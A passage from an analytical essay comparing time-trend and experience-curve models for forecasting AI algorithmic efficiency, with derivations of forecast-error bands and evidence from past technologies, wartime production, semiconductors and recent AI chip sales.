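Forecasting costs from cumulative production requires an assumption about future production, which current work states explicitly. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), which uses methods tested on more than 50 technologies, makes its cost forecasts conditional on deployment. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) cites the evidence in favour of Wright's law and forecasts that the cost per kilogram of launching into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the mass launched grows by 13.3 per cent a year. It also includes scenarios with faster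 and slower growth. A forecast of AI efficiency from cumulative compute likewise needs to state how fast it assumes compute will grow and show how the result changes with other growth rates.

### How far software resembles these technologies

None of the 51 products in Lafond and colleagues' list is software. The closest are transistors, memory chips and hard disks, so the sample is more relevant to hardware efficiency than to algorithms. There is still some reason to expect a similar pattern in algorithms, because Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies improve faster than beer or chemicals but follow the same kind of curve. This contradicts the common belief that exponential progress is unique to computing.

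However, AI is advancing much faster than any technology in the sample. The cost of most of the 51 products fell by less than 10 per cent a year. Hard disks, the fastest to improve, got about 1.8 times better each year, compared with 2.8 times for AI algorithms if their efficiency doubles every eight months. At that rate, algorithms would improve more in three months than sodium would in a ten-year forecast, which covers a 12 per cent fall in cost. Compute for notable AI models has also grown 4.1-fold a year, while cumulative output of laser diodes, the fastest-growing product, rose about 2.3-fold. The typical hindcast errors therefore can't simply be applied to AI.

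Algorithmic efficiency is also harder to measure than the price of a commodity such as ammonia, which is the same product in any decade. Efficiency has no market price, and researchers measure it at a fixed level of performance that may interest developers for only a few years. The estimates contain errors, so a poor score in an AI hindcast could reflect a bad model or bad data.

Software has no agreed measure of output. Lafond and colleagues excluded DNA sequencing, despite its significant rate of improvement, because they had no production data. Hindcasts on chemicals and solar panels can't help choose between training compute, research compute and other candidate measures, because the natural measure of output in those industries was the amount of product made.

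## How large the forecast errors should be

The typical errors for past technologies don't carry over to AI, so a forecaster needs a formula that calculates the expected error from a technology's own record. Farmer and Lafond derived one for the time trend in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), and Lafond and colleagues later extended it to the experience curve. In both versions, the expected error depends on the length of the record, the forecast horizon and how much progress varies from year to year.

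### Costs as a random walk

The usual way to fit a time trend is to draw a straight line through the logarithm of cost and treat each year's deviation as temporary noise. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - \mu + n_t$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly fall, and *nₜ* is a random shock drawn each year from a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation *K*. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so a shock persists until later shocks happen to offset it.

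Suppose a product's price has long fallen by 10 per cent a year and would now be 100 on that trend, but a shortage has pushed it to 130. The fixed line predicts about 90 for next year, because it assumes the price will return to the trend. The random walk predicts 117, 10 per cent below the current price. If the slope were known exactly, the fixed line would be as accurate twenty years ahead as one year ahead, but the random walk's errors would keep growing.

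Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially at short horizons. Most of their series were too short for the standard statistical tests to distinguish the two kinds of noise.

The size of the error follows in a few steps. With *m* yearly changes in the record, the natural estimate of the trend is their average, which depends only on the first and last costs:

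$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_{t-m} - y_t}{m}$$

The forecast for τ years ahead is the current log cost minus τ times this estimate. Subtracting it from the actual outcome leaves

$$\text{error} = \tau(\hat\mu - \mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

The sum contains τ independent shocks, each with variance *K*², so its variance is *K*²τ. The estimated trend averages *m* past shocks and therefore has variance *K*²/*m*. Multiplying the trend's error by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

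$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error}) = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The τ term is the accumulation of future shocks, which no amount of past data can reduce. The τ²/*m* term comes from error in estimating the trend, and it shrinks as the record lengthens. The shocks contribute more until the horizon is as long as the record, after which the trend error is larger. With five yearly changes and a twenty-year horizon, for example, the terms are 20 and 80.

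The same formula applies to the logarithm of efficiency, with the signs reversed.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They used six-year windows, as Lafond and colleagues later did, and made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead.

If the formula is right, dividing each error by *K* and by the square root of τ + τ²/*m* should remove the effects of volatility and horizon, so that a three-year forecast for beer can be compared with a fifteen-year forecast for transistors. The rescaled errors for all technologies should then follow the same distribution, Student's *t*. It resembles the bell curve but has fatter tails, because the forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same few years of data.

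The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another fast year. They replaced the independent shocks with

$$n_t = v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

where the *v*'s are independent and θ is the part of each shock that recurs in the following year. Some correlation of this kind would appear even if the underlying shocks were independent, because many yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging smooths a random walk.

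With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at nearly all horizons, and the rescaled errors closely followed the Student distribution. This match is less impressive because 0.63 was chosen to produce it. Estimating θ separately for each technology gives an average of only about 0.25, and the tests rejected that value. The individual estimates are unreliable because the series are short, and the true value probably varies between technologies. It therefore seems safest to treat 0.63 as a calibration that makes the error bands wide enough, whatever made them too narrow.

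Other checks went better. Removing a random half of the technologies did not change how errors grew with the forecast horizon. Lengthening the record from 4 to 16 yearly changes reduced the errors about as much as the formula predicts, which suggests that rates of progress were fairly stable and that forecasters should use all the data they have. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, but this bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to eleven years ahead.

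The resulting bands can be wide even for a technology with a strong trend. Solar module prices had fallen by about 10 per cent a year for three decades, yet Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### The experience-curve version

In the experience-curve version, each year's fall in log cost is *b* times the growth of the cumulative total, plus a random shock. Lafond and colleagues derive the error variance in the same way:

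$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error}) = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\left(\sum_{\text{future}} x_i\right)^2}{\sum_{\text{past}} x_i^2}\right)$$

where *xᵢ* is the logarithmic growth of the cumulative total in year *i*, and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in cost that experience leaves unexplained. Future shocks accumulate exactly as before. The other term is the error in the estimated exponent, which matters more the further the total is going to grow. If the total always grows at the same rate, this term reduces to τ²/*m*, and the experience curve has the same error formula as the time trend.

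Uneven growth in the past makes the estimate of the exponent more precise. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the sum of the squared yearly increases in the logarithm of the cumulative total. Suppose the logarithm rises by 2 over two years. If it rises by 1 each year, the sum of squares is 2. If it rises by 0 and then 2, the sum is 4, and the variance is half as large. Any change in cost during the year without growth must be noise, but the other year has twice the signal with the same amount of noise.

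In terms of averages, the exponent's contribution becomes

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{r_p^2 + s_p^2}$$

where *r_p* and *r_f* are the average past and future growth rates of the total, and *s_p* is the standard deviation of its past growth. For laser diodes, whose total grew by 0.82 a year with a standard deviation of 0.63, unevenness cuts this contribution by 37 per cent. For solar modules the reduction is 15 per cent, and for milk, whose total grew almost perfectly smoothly, it is practically zero. These gains in precision are real only if experience is what lowers costs. The formula takes that as given.

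Lafond and colleagues also allow for autocorrelation, with a coefficient ρ in place of θ. For long horizons and long records, the correction is a single factor:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error}) \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{(1+\rho)^2}{1+\rho^2}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The numerator is there because each underlying shock eventually changes log cost by 1 + ρ times its original size. The denominator is needed because σ measures year-to-year variation, which already includes part of the repetition. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gives ρ = 0.19, which multiplies the variance by 1.37 and the standard deviation by 1.17. Choosing ρ to match the forecast errors would give about 0.4, but the best value changed with the length of the record and the longest horizon included. Lafond and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is not quite right.

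### An error band for AI

Suppose that *K* is 0.5 for algorithmic efficiency. This is an assumption, and it means that efficiency with a trend of 2.83× a year would grow by between 1.7× and 4.7× in about two-thirds of years. With ten yearly changes on record and a five-year horizon, the standard deviation of the error is

$$0.5\sqrt{5 + \frac{5^2}{10}} = 0.5\sqrt{7.5} \approx 1.37$$

in logarithms, or a factor of 3.9 in either direction. The autocorrelation correction with ρ = 0.19 raises it to 1.60, a factor of 5. (The exact version of the correction gives 1.55.) Using 0.63 in the exact version, as Farmer and Lafond would, gives 1.78, or a factor of nearly 6.

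A third of the uncorrected variance comes from uncertainty about the past trend. After ten years of data, the annual rate is still uncertain by 0.16 in natural log units, and existing estimates differ by about that much. For example, Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year, which is 0.21 log units higher than the 2.83× used here.

In the earlier example of a slowdown in compute growth, the time trend predicted a five-year efficiency gain of 181×, while the experience curve predicted 17×. The difference, 2.35 in logarithms, is 1.7 standard deviations of the time trend's forecast error without the correction and 1.5 with it. With the correction, the 95 per cent band around the time trend's forecast runs from about 8× to about 4,200×, so an outcome of 17× would fall inside it.

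One episode of this kind may therefore fail to settle which model is right. If both models have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.60, an outcome that exactly matched one model's forecast would be only about three times as likely under that model as under the other. Choosing the model with the closer forecast would give the wrong answer nearly a quarter of the time.

The experience curve's error band is somewhat narrower in a slowdown, because cumulative compute grows less and an error in the exponent has less effect. The standard deviation is 1.20 without the correction and about 1.4 with it. The time trend's forecast is therefore about 1.7 corrected standard deviations from the experience curve's, still below the usual threshold of two.

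Waiting longer would not help much to distinguish the models. If the slowdown continued for ten years, the gap between them would widen to about 5.0, but the time trend's corrected standard deviation would grow to 2.6, so the gap would be only 1.9 standard deviations. A longer record before the slowdown would not help much either, because even if the trend were known perfectly, five years of future shocks would leave the gap at 1.8 standard deviations.

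The result depends heavily on *K*. The five-year gap would reach two corrected standard deviations only if *K* were below about 0.37. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster tend to have noisier progress, and their data provide a rough check on the assumed value. A curve fitted to the logarithms of *K* and the improvement rate gives *K* = 0.52 for a technology that improves 2.83× a year. A straight line fitted to the same data gives 0.81, which would make the gap between the models less than one standard deviation. Both fits extrapolate, because DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, improved only about 2.3× a year.

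Measurement error, by contrast, would make the long-range error bands too wide. If researchers overestimate efficiency in one year and correct the mistake the next, the recorded changes look volatile even though the error doesn't accumulate, and a value of *K* calculated from those changes would carry that volatility into the long-range forecast. How decisive a real slowdown would be therefore depends partly on how accurately researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency from year to year.

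### When compute must be forecast too

The experience-curve errors so far are all for conditional forecasts, which predict efficiency for a given path of cumulative compute. An unconditional forecast predicts efficiency at a particular date without knowing that path. With an experience curve, this requires forecasting compute too, so the efficiency error also includes any error in the compute forecast.

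Let *G* be the actual logarithmic growth of cumulative compute over the forecast period and *Ĝ* the predicted growth. The actual gain in log efficiency is *bG* plus shocks, while the forecast is *b̂Ĝ*. The difference between them is

$$bG - \hat b\hat G + \text{shocks} = b(G-\hat G) + (b-\hat b)\hat G + \text{shocks}$$

The error in the exponent and the shocks already appear in the conditional formula. If errors in the compute forecast are independent of both, and have standard deviation *s*, then

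$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{unconditional}) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{conditional}) + b^2 s^2$$

This example uses the corrected standard deviation of 1.60 and an exponent of 0.74. If a five-year forecast of cumulative compute is typically off by a factor of three, *s* is 1.10 and the total standard deviation rises to 1.80, so the efficiency forecast is typically off by a factor of 6. If the compute forecast is typically off by a factor of ten, the total is 2.34, and the efficiency forecast is also off by a factor of about ten.

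The two errors may not be independent. Lower costs can increase demand, so if efficiency improves faster than expected, developers may buy more compute than forecast. The two errors would then tend to push the forecast in the same direction, and the variance would be larger than the formula gives.

For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues found that the experience curve gave slightly narrower forecast bands than the time trend, because it left a little less of the yearly variation unexplained (0.145 against 0.153). In a ten-year forecast, a typical error of about 60 per cent in forecast production would remove that advantage. This estimate does not allow for autocorrelation.

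Production may also be harder to forecast than cost. Farmer and Lafond report that production seems more likely to depart systematically from exponential growth, and note that a projection of nuclear power from past production would have been far more optimistic in 1980 than in 2015. The time trend doesn't require a production forecast, but a value of *K* measured while compute grew steadily does not account for a change in that growth.

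Another approach is to publish a separate forecast for each of several paths the input could take. Way and colleagues, in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, do this for solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. They specify how much of each technology the world will build under a fast transition away from fossil fuels, a slow one, or none, and state that they are not forecasting deployment.

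For each technology, they simulate many possible futures. Each simulation draws an experience exponent from the range that the historical data allow, then adds a random shock every year, with ρ set to 0.19 throughout. The median cost at any level of cumulative production is the same in all three scenarios, but the technology reaches that level at different times. In the fast transition, the 95 per cent band for solar electricity in 2050 runs from roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

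In hindcasts by Way and colleagues, most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95 per cent bands. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate, but their bands were wide because the data were volatile and covered a short period.

Many of the large energy models behind climate policy limit how fast deployment can grow or how low costs can fall. In one set of 2,905 projections from such models, the cost of solar systems fell by an average of 2.6 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020, and by less than 6 per cent a year in every projection. The actual cost fell by 15 per cent a year. Using many varied scenarios did not prevent this error, because nearly all the models had similar limits.

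The table below gives AI forecasts in the same form, using the experience curve with three growth rates for yearly training compute. The forecasts again use an exponent of 0.74, *K* = 0.5, ten years of data and the autocorrelation correction. Each range covers about two-thirds of outcomes.

| Growth of yearly compute | Median five-year efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 17× | 4× to 70× |
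| 4.1× a year | 181× | 37× to 900× |
| 6× a year | 685× | 120× to 3,900× |

The median is safer to report than the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.60, the bias Alberth described makes the mean 3.6 times as large as the median.

The ranges in neighbouring rows overlap, so a large efficiency gain alone would not show which compute path led to it. The table also does not give the probability of each path. The forecasting textbook section OTexts' *4.5 Scenario forecasting* points out that every scenario in such a set may be unlikely. A single unconditional forecast still requires assigning probabilities to the scenarios and combining the ranges.

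These ranges also leave out uncertainty about whose experience to count. If one laboratory's total compute and the world's grow at different rates, they give different exponents and different forecasts. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of electrolysers, lists whose experience to count among its open questions, along with whether experience with one variant of a technology improves the others.

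The error formulas also can't show that experience causes the improvement. Lafond and colleagues showed that the forecast errors are compatible with a true experience curve, but did not test whether they fit a spurious one equally well.

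## Does experience cause improvement, or only accompany it?

If experience lowers costs, cost and cumulative output will fit a power law. They may fit one just as well if falling prices attract more buyers, or if research improves a product while its market happens to be growing. Which explanation is correct matters most when forecasting the effect of a deliberate change in compute.

The idea that experience causes improvement owes much to the economist Kenneth Arrow. According to Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, growth theorists of the 1950s had treated technological progress as a function of time alone. Arrow objected in 1962 that "trend projections are basically a confession of ignorance" and that they give policymakers nothing to act on. He built on Wright's finding about airframes, but concluded from theories of learning that people learn by solving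 new problems, not by repeating old ones. On that view, a tenth identical training run would teach developers very little, even though it would add as much to cumulative compute as the first.

### When lower prices raise output

Nordhaus's argument needs only two equations. Let *p* be the yearly rate at which cost falls and *r* the growth rate of output, which is also the growth rate of cumulative output if growth is steady:

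$$p = h + br, \qquad r = z + \varepsilon p$$

As before, *h* is progress that comes with the calendar and *b* is the true experience exponent. Demand would grow at the rate *z* even if prices stayed the same, and each one per cent fall in price raises it by a further ε per cent. Solving the equations gives the exponent that a forecaster would measure:

$$\frac{p}{r} = \frac{h+bz}{z+\varepsilon h} = b + \frac{h(1-\varepsilon b)}{z+\varepsilon h}$$

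The last term is the bias. It is positive whenever εb is less than 1. If the true exponent is 0.25, this holds for any demand elasticity below 4.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that experience has no effect (*b* = 0) and demand grows only because prices fall (*z* = 0). If costs fall by 10 per cent a year and ε is 2, output grows by 20 per cent a year and the measured exponent is 0.5. This exponent is 1/ε, so it reflects only how customers respond to prices. A forecaster who took it as the effect of experience would report that each doubling of output cuts costs by 29 per cent, but a subsidy that doubled output would not lower costs.

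Demand feedback alone does not create the bias in this model. If *h* is zero, the measured exponent equals *b* no matter how strongly buyers respond to prices. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, cite simulations by Thompson in which demand is elastic and regressions find an effect of experience even though cost depends only on time and persistent shocks.

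With AI compute, the feedback also requires a large enough increase in demand, because doubling algorithmic efficiency raises total compute only if people respond by wanting more than twice as many results. Spending on AI compute has risen along with efficiency, which could reflect this feedback or just investors' higher expectations of AI.

### A wartime experiment

To isolate the effect of experience, a researcher needs output to change unevenly and for reasons unrelated to cost. American arms production in the Second World War nearly meets these conditions. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the needs of the battlefield largely determined what the armed forces ordered. Price was an official criterion for placing contracts in 1940, but it was not among the three criteria in use by March 1942.

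Production later levelled off and fell instead of growing exponentially. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. This is evidence against economies of scale as the main explanation. But labour per car would also have kept falling under a time trend, so separating the effects of time and experience requires data on many products with different production histories.

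Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets, partly from Ford's archives and a formerly classified munitions handbook. For each, they estimated how much cost fell as experience grew and how much it would have fallen anyway. In the labour data, hours per unit fell by 6.6 per cent a month (in logarithms) while experience grew by 20.1 per cent. With an exponent of 0.217 on experience, experience accounts for 4.4 points of the fall and time for the other 2.2, or a third.

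| Data | Series | Exponent without a time trend | Exponent with a time trend | Share of cost decline credited to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 0.253 | 0.217 | 33% |
| Early and late unit costs of munitions | 523 | 0.098 | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices by War Department branch | 7 | 0.189 | 0.106 | 54% |

The researchers conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. In the two datasets on costs and prices, leaving out time made the exponent on experience about 1.8 times as large, which is the kind of error Nordhaus warned about. Current monthly output had a negligible effect once the regressions included both experience and time.

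The even split is a rough average of results that vary considerably. According to the *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (2021), the effect of experience on contract prices disappears if each branch has its own time trend, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original figure. The labour result holds under the same change. But the labour exponent halves if the previous month's experience is used instead of the current month's, and the cost-reducing time trend disappears in another specification that allows errors to persist from month to month.

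The researchers also had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war. For aircraft, they assumed pre-war output was about a fifth of wartime output, so they treated the 680 P-61 fighters built during the war as if about 136 had come before. If all such estimates for the contract data were twenty times too high, time would explain the entire fall in prices. A twofold error would change little.

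Demand was not completely independent of cost either. The military may have favoured the cheaper of two similar aircraft, and an efficient supplier could hope for more orders. A larger limitation is that the study had no monthly research data for individual products, so "experience" includes anything that grew with production of a particular product, such as research on it. The labour figures may also reflect investment in machinery. Thompson found that added capital explained much of the productivity gain that earlier work on Liberty cargo ships had credited to learning.

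*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) provides newer causal evidence from wartime aircraft production. It isolates changes in demand by using shifts in the military's need for different types of aircraft, such as those for different strategic roles. Higher demand raised productivity, by 0.2 per cent for each one per cent rise in demand according to a preliminary estimate in Ilzetzki's 2021 slides. The gains came mainly in plants that were short of capacity, which improved their production methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism.

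This supports the claim that output affects productivity, but the effect comes from pressure as much as from accumulated practice. If AI developers behave similarly, a cap on compute could slow efficiency gains by leaving less compute for experiments, but it could also speed them up by giving developers with more demand than compute a stronger reason to look for savings.

### Research as a common cause

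Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved substantially while there was no commercial production. The improvements came from research and development that created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller. Cumulative production can't explain these improvements, but cumulative research still could, so the finding is stronger evidence against using production as the input than for using calendar time.

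*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to testing time against effort. It compares performance in 28 technological domains with both the date and the number of patents. An exponential function of time explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in log performance in every domain, while a power law in patents explained less than half the variation in nine of them. The 2014 working paper by Magee and colleagues reports that the relation between patents and performance broke down where patents had not grown exponentially, even though performance kept improving exponentially.

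This is the pattern a time-trend model predicts, and it comes from cases where research effort and time did not move together. But patents are a poor measure of research effort. Firms differ in how readily they patent, and some patents may matter far more than others, so a weak fit could come from the measure even if research caused all the improvement. The working paper suggests that experience curves may suit a single design in one factory, whereas time trends suit improvement across a succession of designs, as in most algorithmic progress.

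*What's Experience Got to Do With It?* (Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, 2000) is the study that looks most directly inside a company. It fitted experience curves to 221 specialty chemicals from one large producer, then used the company's research records and staff knowledge to find out why some costs had fallen faster than others. The products with the strongest experience curves had received specific attention, particularly research on how to make them. Production experience had generally neither prompted nor informed that research.

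A company could expect a chemical that had sold in large quantities to keep selling well, and the more it expected to make, the more a cheaper process was worth. Cumulative output therefore predicted research, which lowered costs. The same incentive exists in AI. A method that saves 10 per cent of training compute is worth $100 million to a developer that plans to spend $1 billion on training, but only $1 million to one that plans to spend $10 million.

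If this is the main mechanism, planned compute matters more than past compute. A credible announcement that training runs will stop growing could reduce efficiency research immediately, several years before growth in cumulative compute fully slowed.

### Replies from defenders of the experience curve

Psychologists have direct evidence that practice improves performance. In experiments on tasks such as reading inverted text, people get faster with repetition, following a power law. Because the experimenter controls the amount of practice, the direction of causation is clear. These experiments establish that learning by doing exists, but not how much it affects an industry's costs.

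Another reply is that Nordhaus's estimates are unstable because of the data, not the model. In the wartime labour data, most products' exponents changed fairly little when Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer added a time trend. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.37, compared with 0.009 in Nordhaus's 34 industries. That is higher but still weak, and it falls to 0.16 after a correction for pre-war experience. More data can also help. In a study of defects at a car plant, Levitt, List and Syverson found that time and experience had opposite signs in weekly data but not in the larger daily dataset.

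Defenders can also point out, as Arrow did, that time itself does not cause anything. When Bahk and Gort accounted for the age of the equipment in new factories, the effect of calendar time disappeared or even reversed. Progress that had looked automatic apparently came from investment in newer machines. For renewable energy, Söderholm and Sundqvist found that adding a time trend tended to absorb the effect of research but left the experience exponent relatively stable.

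Experience curves may still be useful for policy despite the findings of Sinclair and colleagues. If extra output reliably leads companies to do more research, then raising output will lower costs indirectly. Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues worked out conditions under which an experience-curve exponent is still valid in climate-policy models, even though experience only stands in for the real causes. But a policy may break the link between output and research. A government that buys a product without creating any expectation of later sales adds to cumulative output but gives companies little reason to invest in research.

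### Forecasting a deliberate change

Correlation is enough for a forecast, even when compute growth changes, as long as whatever has linked compute and efficiency continues to operate. Suppose good research ideas become scarce and investors respond by cutting compute growth from 4.1× to 2× a year. Efficiency gains would slow as well, and an experience curve might forecast them accurately even if compute had no effect on efficiency. Now suppose governments impose the same slowdown in compute while ideas remain plentiful. Efficiency gains would then slow only to the extent that they depend on compute, and a curve fitted to past correlations could be badly wrong.

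Hindcasts do not measure that effect, because any predictor that kept moving with cost does well in them. The wartime shares give some idea of how much a forecast depends on it. For the earlier five-year slowdown, the two models forecast efficiency gains of 17× and 181×. The gain would be about 38× if time accounted for a third of past algorithmic progress, the share in the wartime labour data, and about 72× if it accounted for 60 per cent, the share in the munitions data.

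There is no strong reason to expect experience and time to contribute the same shares of improvement in algorithms as they did in bombers and trucks. Even for the same product, the shares depend on how fast experience grows. If wartime experience had grown half as fast, with the same exponent and time trend, time would have accounted for half the fall in labour per unit instead of a third. Replacing these wartime shares with estimates for algorithms would require a causal model of AI research.

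The error probably inflates the exponent, though by how much is less clear. Nordhaus warns that policy models with inflated exponents exaggerate how much today's output will lower future costs, and so favour technologies wrongly credited with fast learning. An inflated exponent would also exaggerate how much a cap on compute slows algorithmic progress. Regulators who relied on it would lower the cap too slowly as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a dangerous model.

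## Computer chips: time, volume and research effort

Chip makers have sold a countable product for decades, so experience can be measured more directly for chips than for algorithms. Lafond and colleagues fitted both models to transistors, to DRAM (the working memory of computers) and to hard disks, which are not chips but improved alongside them.

| Product | Yearly fall in price | Yearly growth of cumulative output | Experience exponent | Unexplained by time trend | Unexplained by experience curve |
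|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.85 | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| DRAM | 36% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Hard disks | 45% | 84% | 0.91 | 0.314 | 0.364 |

The last two columns give the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log price that each model leaves unexplained. The experience curve fits transistors slightly better, the time trend fits hard disks clearly better, and the two fit DRAM equally well.

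The published figures also include how unevenly each total grew, so we can work out what a regression on both time and experience would find. For transistors, the exponent is about 0.70 with a standard error of 0.3, and time accounts for a further fall of about 9 per cent a year. Experience would then explain about four-fifths of the improvement. For hard disks, the exponent is −0.54 with a standard error of 0.56, so prices fell slightly less in years when the total grew fastest. The transistor data are evidence against a pure time trend, and the disk data are evidence against a pure experience curve with an exponent of 0.91, in each case by somewhat more than two standard errors. Neither result is strong, because there are only 37 yearly changes for transistors and 18 for disks, and Lafond and colleagues had to estimate the starting totals.

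All three series are also probably closer to prices than to costs. In DRAM, the unexplained variation is a factor of about 1.5 in a typical year. Gluts and shortages seem more likely to cause swings that large than sudden changes in how well factories work.

### The effort behind Moore's law

A steady trend over time can hide a large increase in effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), citing the working paper, reports that research productivity in semiconductors, meaning the percentage growth in density per researcher, fell by about 6.8 per cent a year. At that rate, productivity falls 18-fold in a little over 40 years.

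This rules out the simplest model based on effort, in which a fixed number of researchers produces a fixed percentage gain each year. A model with diminishing returns survives. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues borrowed for AI is one, and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

*E* now stands for the number of researchers and *A* for chip density. Growth stays constant only if the rise in *E*^λ exactly offsets the fall in *A*^(−β), which requires

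$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of density}}{\text{growth rate of effort}} = \frac{0.347}{0.068} \approx 5.1$$

The 0.347 corresponds to a doubling every two years, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of density. This exponent of about five is much higher than those in the table because the number of researchers grew far more slowly than the number of transistors. An exponent estimated for one input therefore shouldn't be used for another.

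Moore's law determines only the ratio of λ to β, but forecasts depend on the value of each. Suppose the industry had kept its research effort at the level of the early 1970s for the next 43 years. If progress depended on time alone, density would have doubled about 21 times, a gain of about 3 million-fold. If λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast at any given density, it would have doubled only 10 times, a gain of about 1,000-fold. If λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, it would have doubled 13 times. All three versions fit what actually happened, since effort kept growing.

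Bloom and colleagues attribute the steady exponential growth to rising research effort that made up for falling productivity. If they are right, a forecaster who extrapolated the trend in 1970 was implicitly forecasting an 18-fold rise in research effort, and Moore's law was accurate but not inevitable. But the growth in effort does not by itself show that the effort was necessary, because a chip company in a growing market can afford more researchers each year whether or not the additional ones speed up progress.

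### An informal comparison of years and investment

AI forecasters have discussed the same history in an informal online exchange about whether to predict METR's time horizon from compute or from the date. One participant argued that a straight line over time was the better guide until AI automates much of programmers' work. In support, he reported quick fits of Moore's law, including a plot made by the AI model Claude. In these fits, the chip industry's yearly revenue and investment predicted chip progress rather poorly. Cumulative investment did notably better, and the calendar year did slightly better still. Lagging the investment figures by three years made no important difference.

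These were fits to past data, not hindcasts, and the participants did not publish a full analysis. The fits stopped at about 2010, which the participant took as the end of Moore's law in its original form. He expected cumulative investment to fit better after that date, but only because investment had slowed in response to the end of Moore's law. In that case, the correlation after 2010 would reflect the effect of progress on investment.

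Differences in smoothness alone would also produce this ranking of the three predictors. Chip density rose very steadily, whereas the industry's yearly spending goes through booms and slumps that mostly disappear from the cumulative total. The fact that years and cumulative investment predict density about equally well is therefore weak evidence about what caused it to rise.

The first participant accepted that a massive change in investment would break the trend, so another asked why a moderate change wouldn't bend it. The reply was that progress depends on steps taken in sequence. Engineers have to build one generation of chips, and learn what goes wrong with it, before they can finish the next. More money pays for more attempts in parallel but does little to shorten the sequence, which corresponds to a low λ in the equation above. The participant who replied also suggested that some things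 get harder over time and others easier, and that these effects usually cancel out unless they are very large. For instance, better chips may help engineers design the next ones. The cancellation would explain a straight line, but nobody in the exchange explained why it should be so exact.

Lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, is another example. Researchers demonstrated an early form of printing with extreme ultraviolet light in 1986, and chip makers needed the technique decades later for their 3-nanometre generation. Few forecasters in 1990 would have predicted this route. The long delay fits the idea that progress follows a sequence of steps that money cannot speed up much, but larger budgets in the 1990s might have brought the technique into factories sooner.

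The participants also noticed that, over time, each doubling of cumulative investment had come with more doublings of performance, though they had expected fewer. This is compatible with what Bloom and colleagues found, because the two measures can move in different directions. Suppose that density keeps growing at 0.347 a year while the growth of cumulative investment slows from 0.10 to 0.07. The measured exponent, or doublings of density per doubling of investment, then rises from 3.5 to 5. Each extra researcher or dollar still adds less percentage growth than the one before. A forecaster who fitted an experience curve to progress that actually depended on calendar time would see the exponent rise in this way.

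One participant objected to the comparison, arguing that chips are a classic case of learning in production, while the time horizon depends on the scale of a model's inputs. If he is right, even a clear result for semiconductors would be weak evidence about AI ability. It would still be relevant to hardware efficiency, which helps make larger training runs affordable.

### AI chips since 2023

According to Epoch AI's figures, AI chip sales grew sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This slowdown in growth allows a rough test of whether volume drives improvement. If it does, performance per dollar should have risen fastest during or soon after the 2023 surge.

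An Epoch AI series divides the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then sped up to roughly a doubling every year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its newer Blackwell chips.

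The quarterly figures allow a split between the growth that came from spending and the growth that came from better value:

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Total performance sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | 5.9× | 1.03× | 6.1× |
| First quarter of 2024 to first quarter of 2025 | 1.9× | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| First to fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4× | 1.5× | 2.1× |

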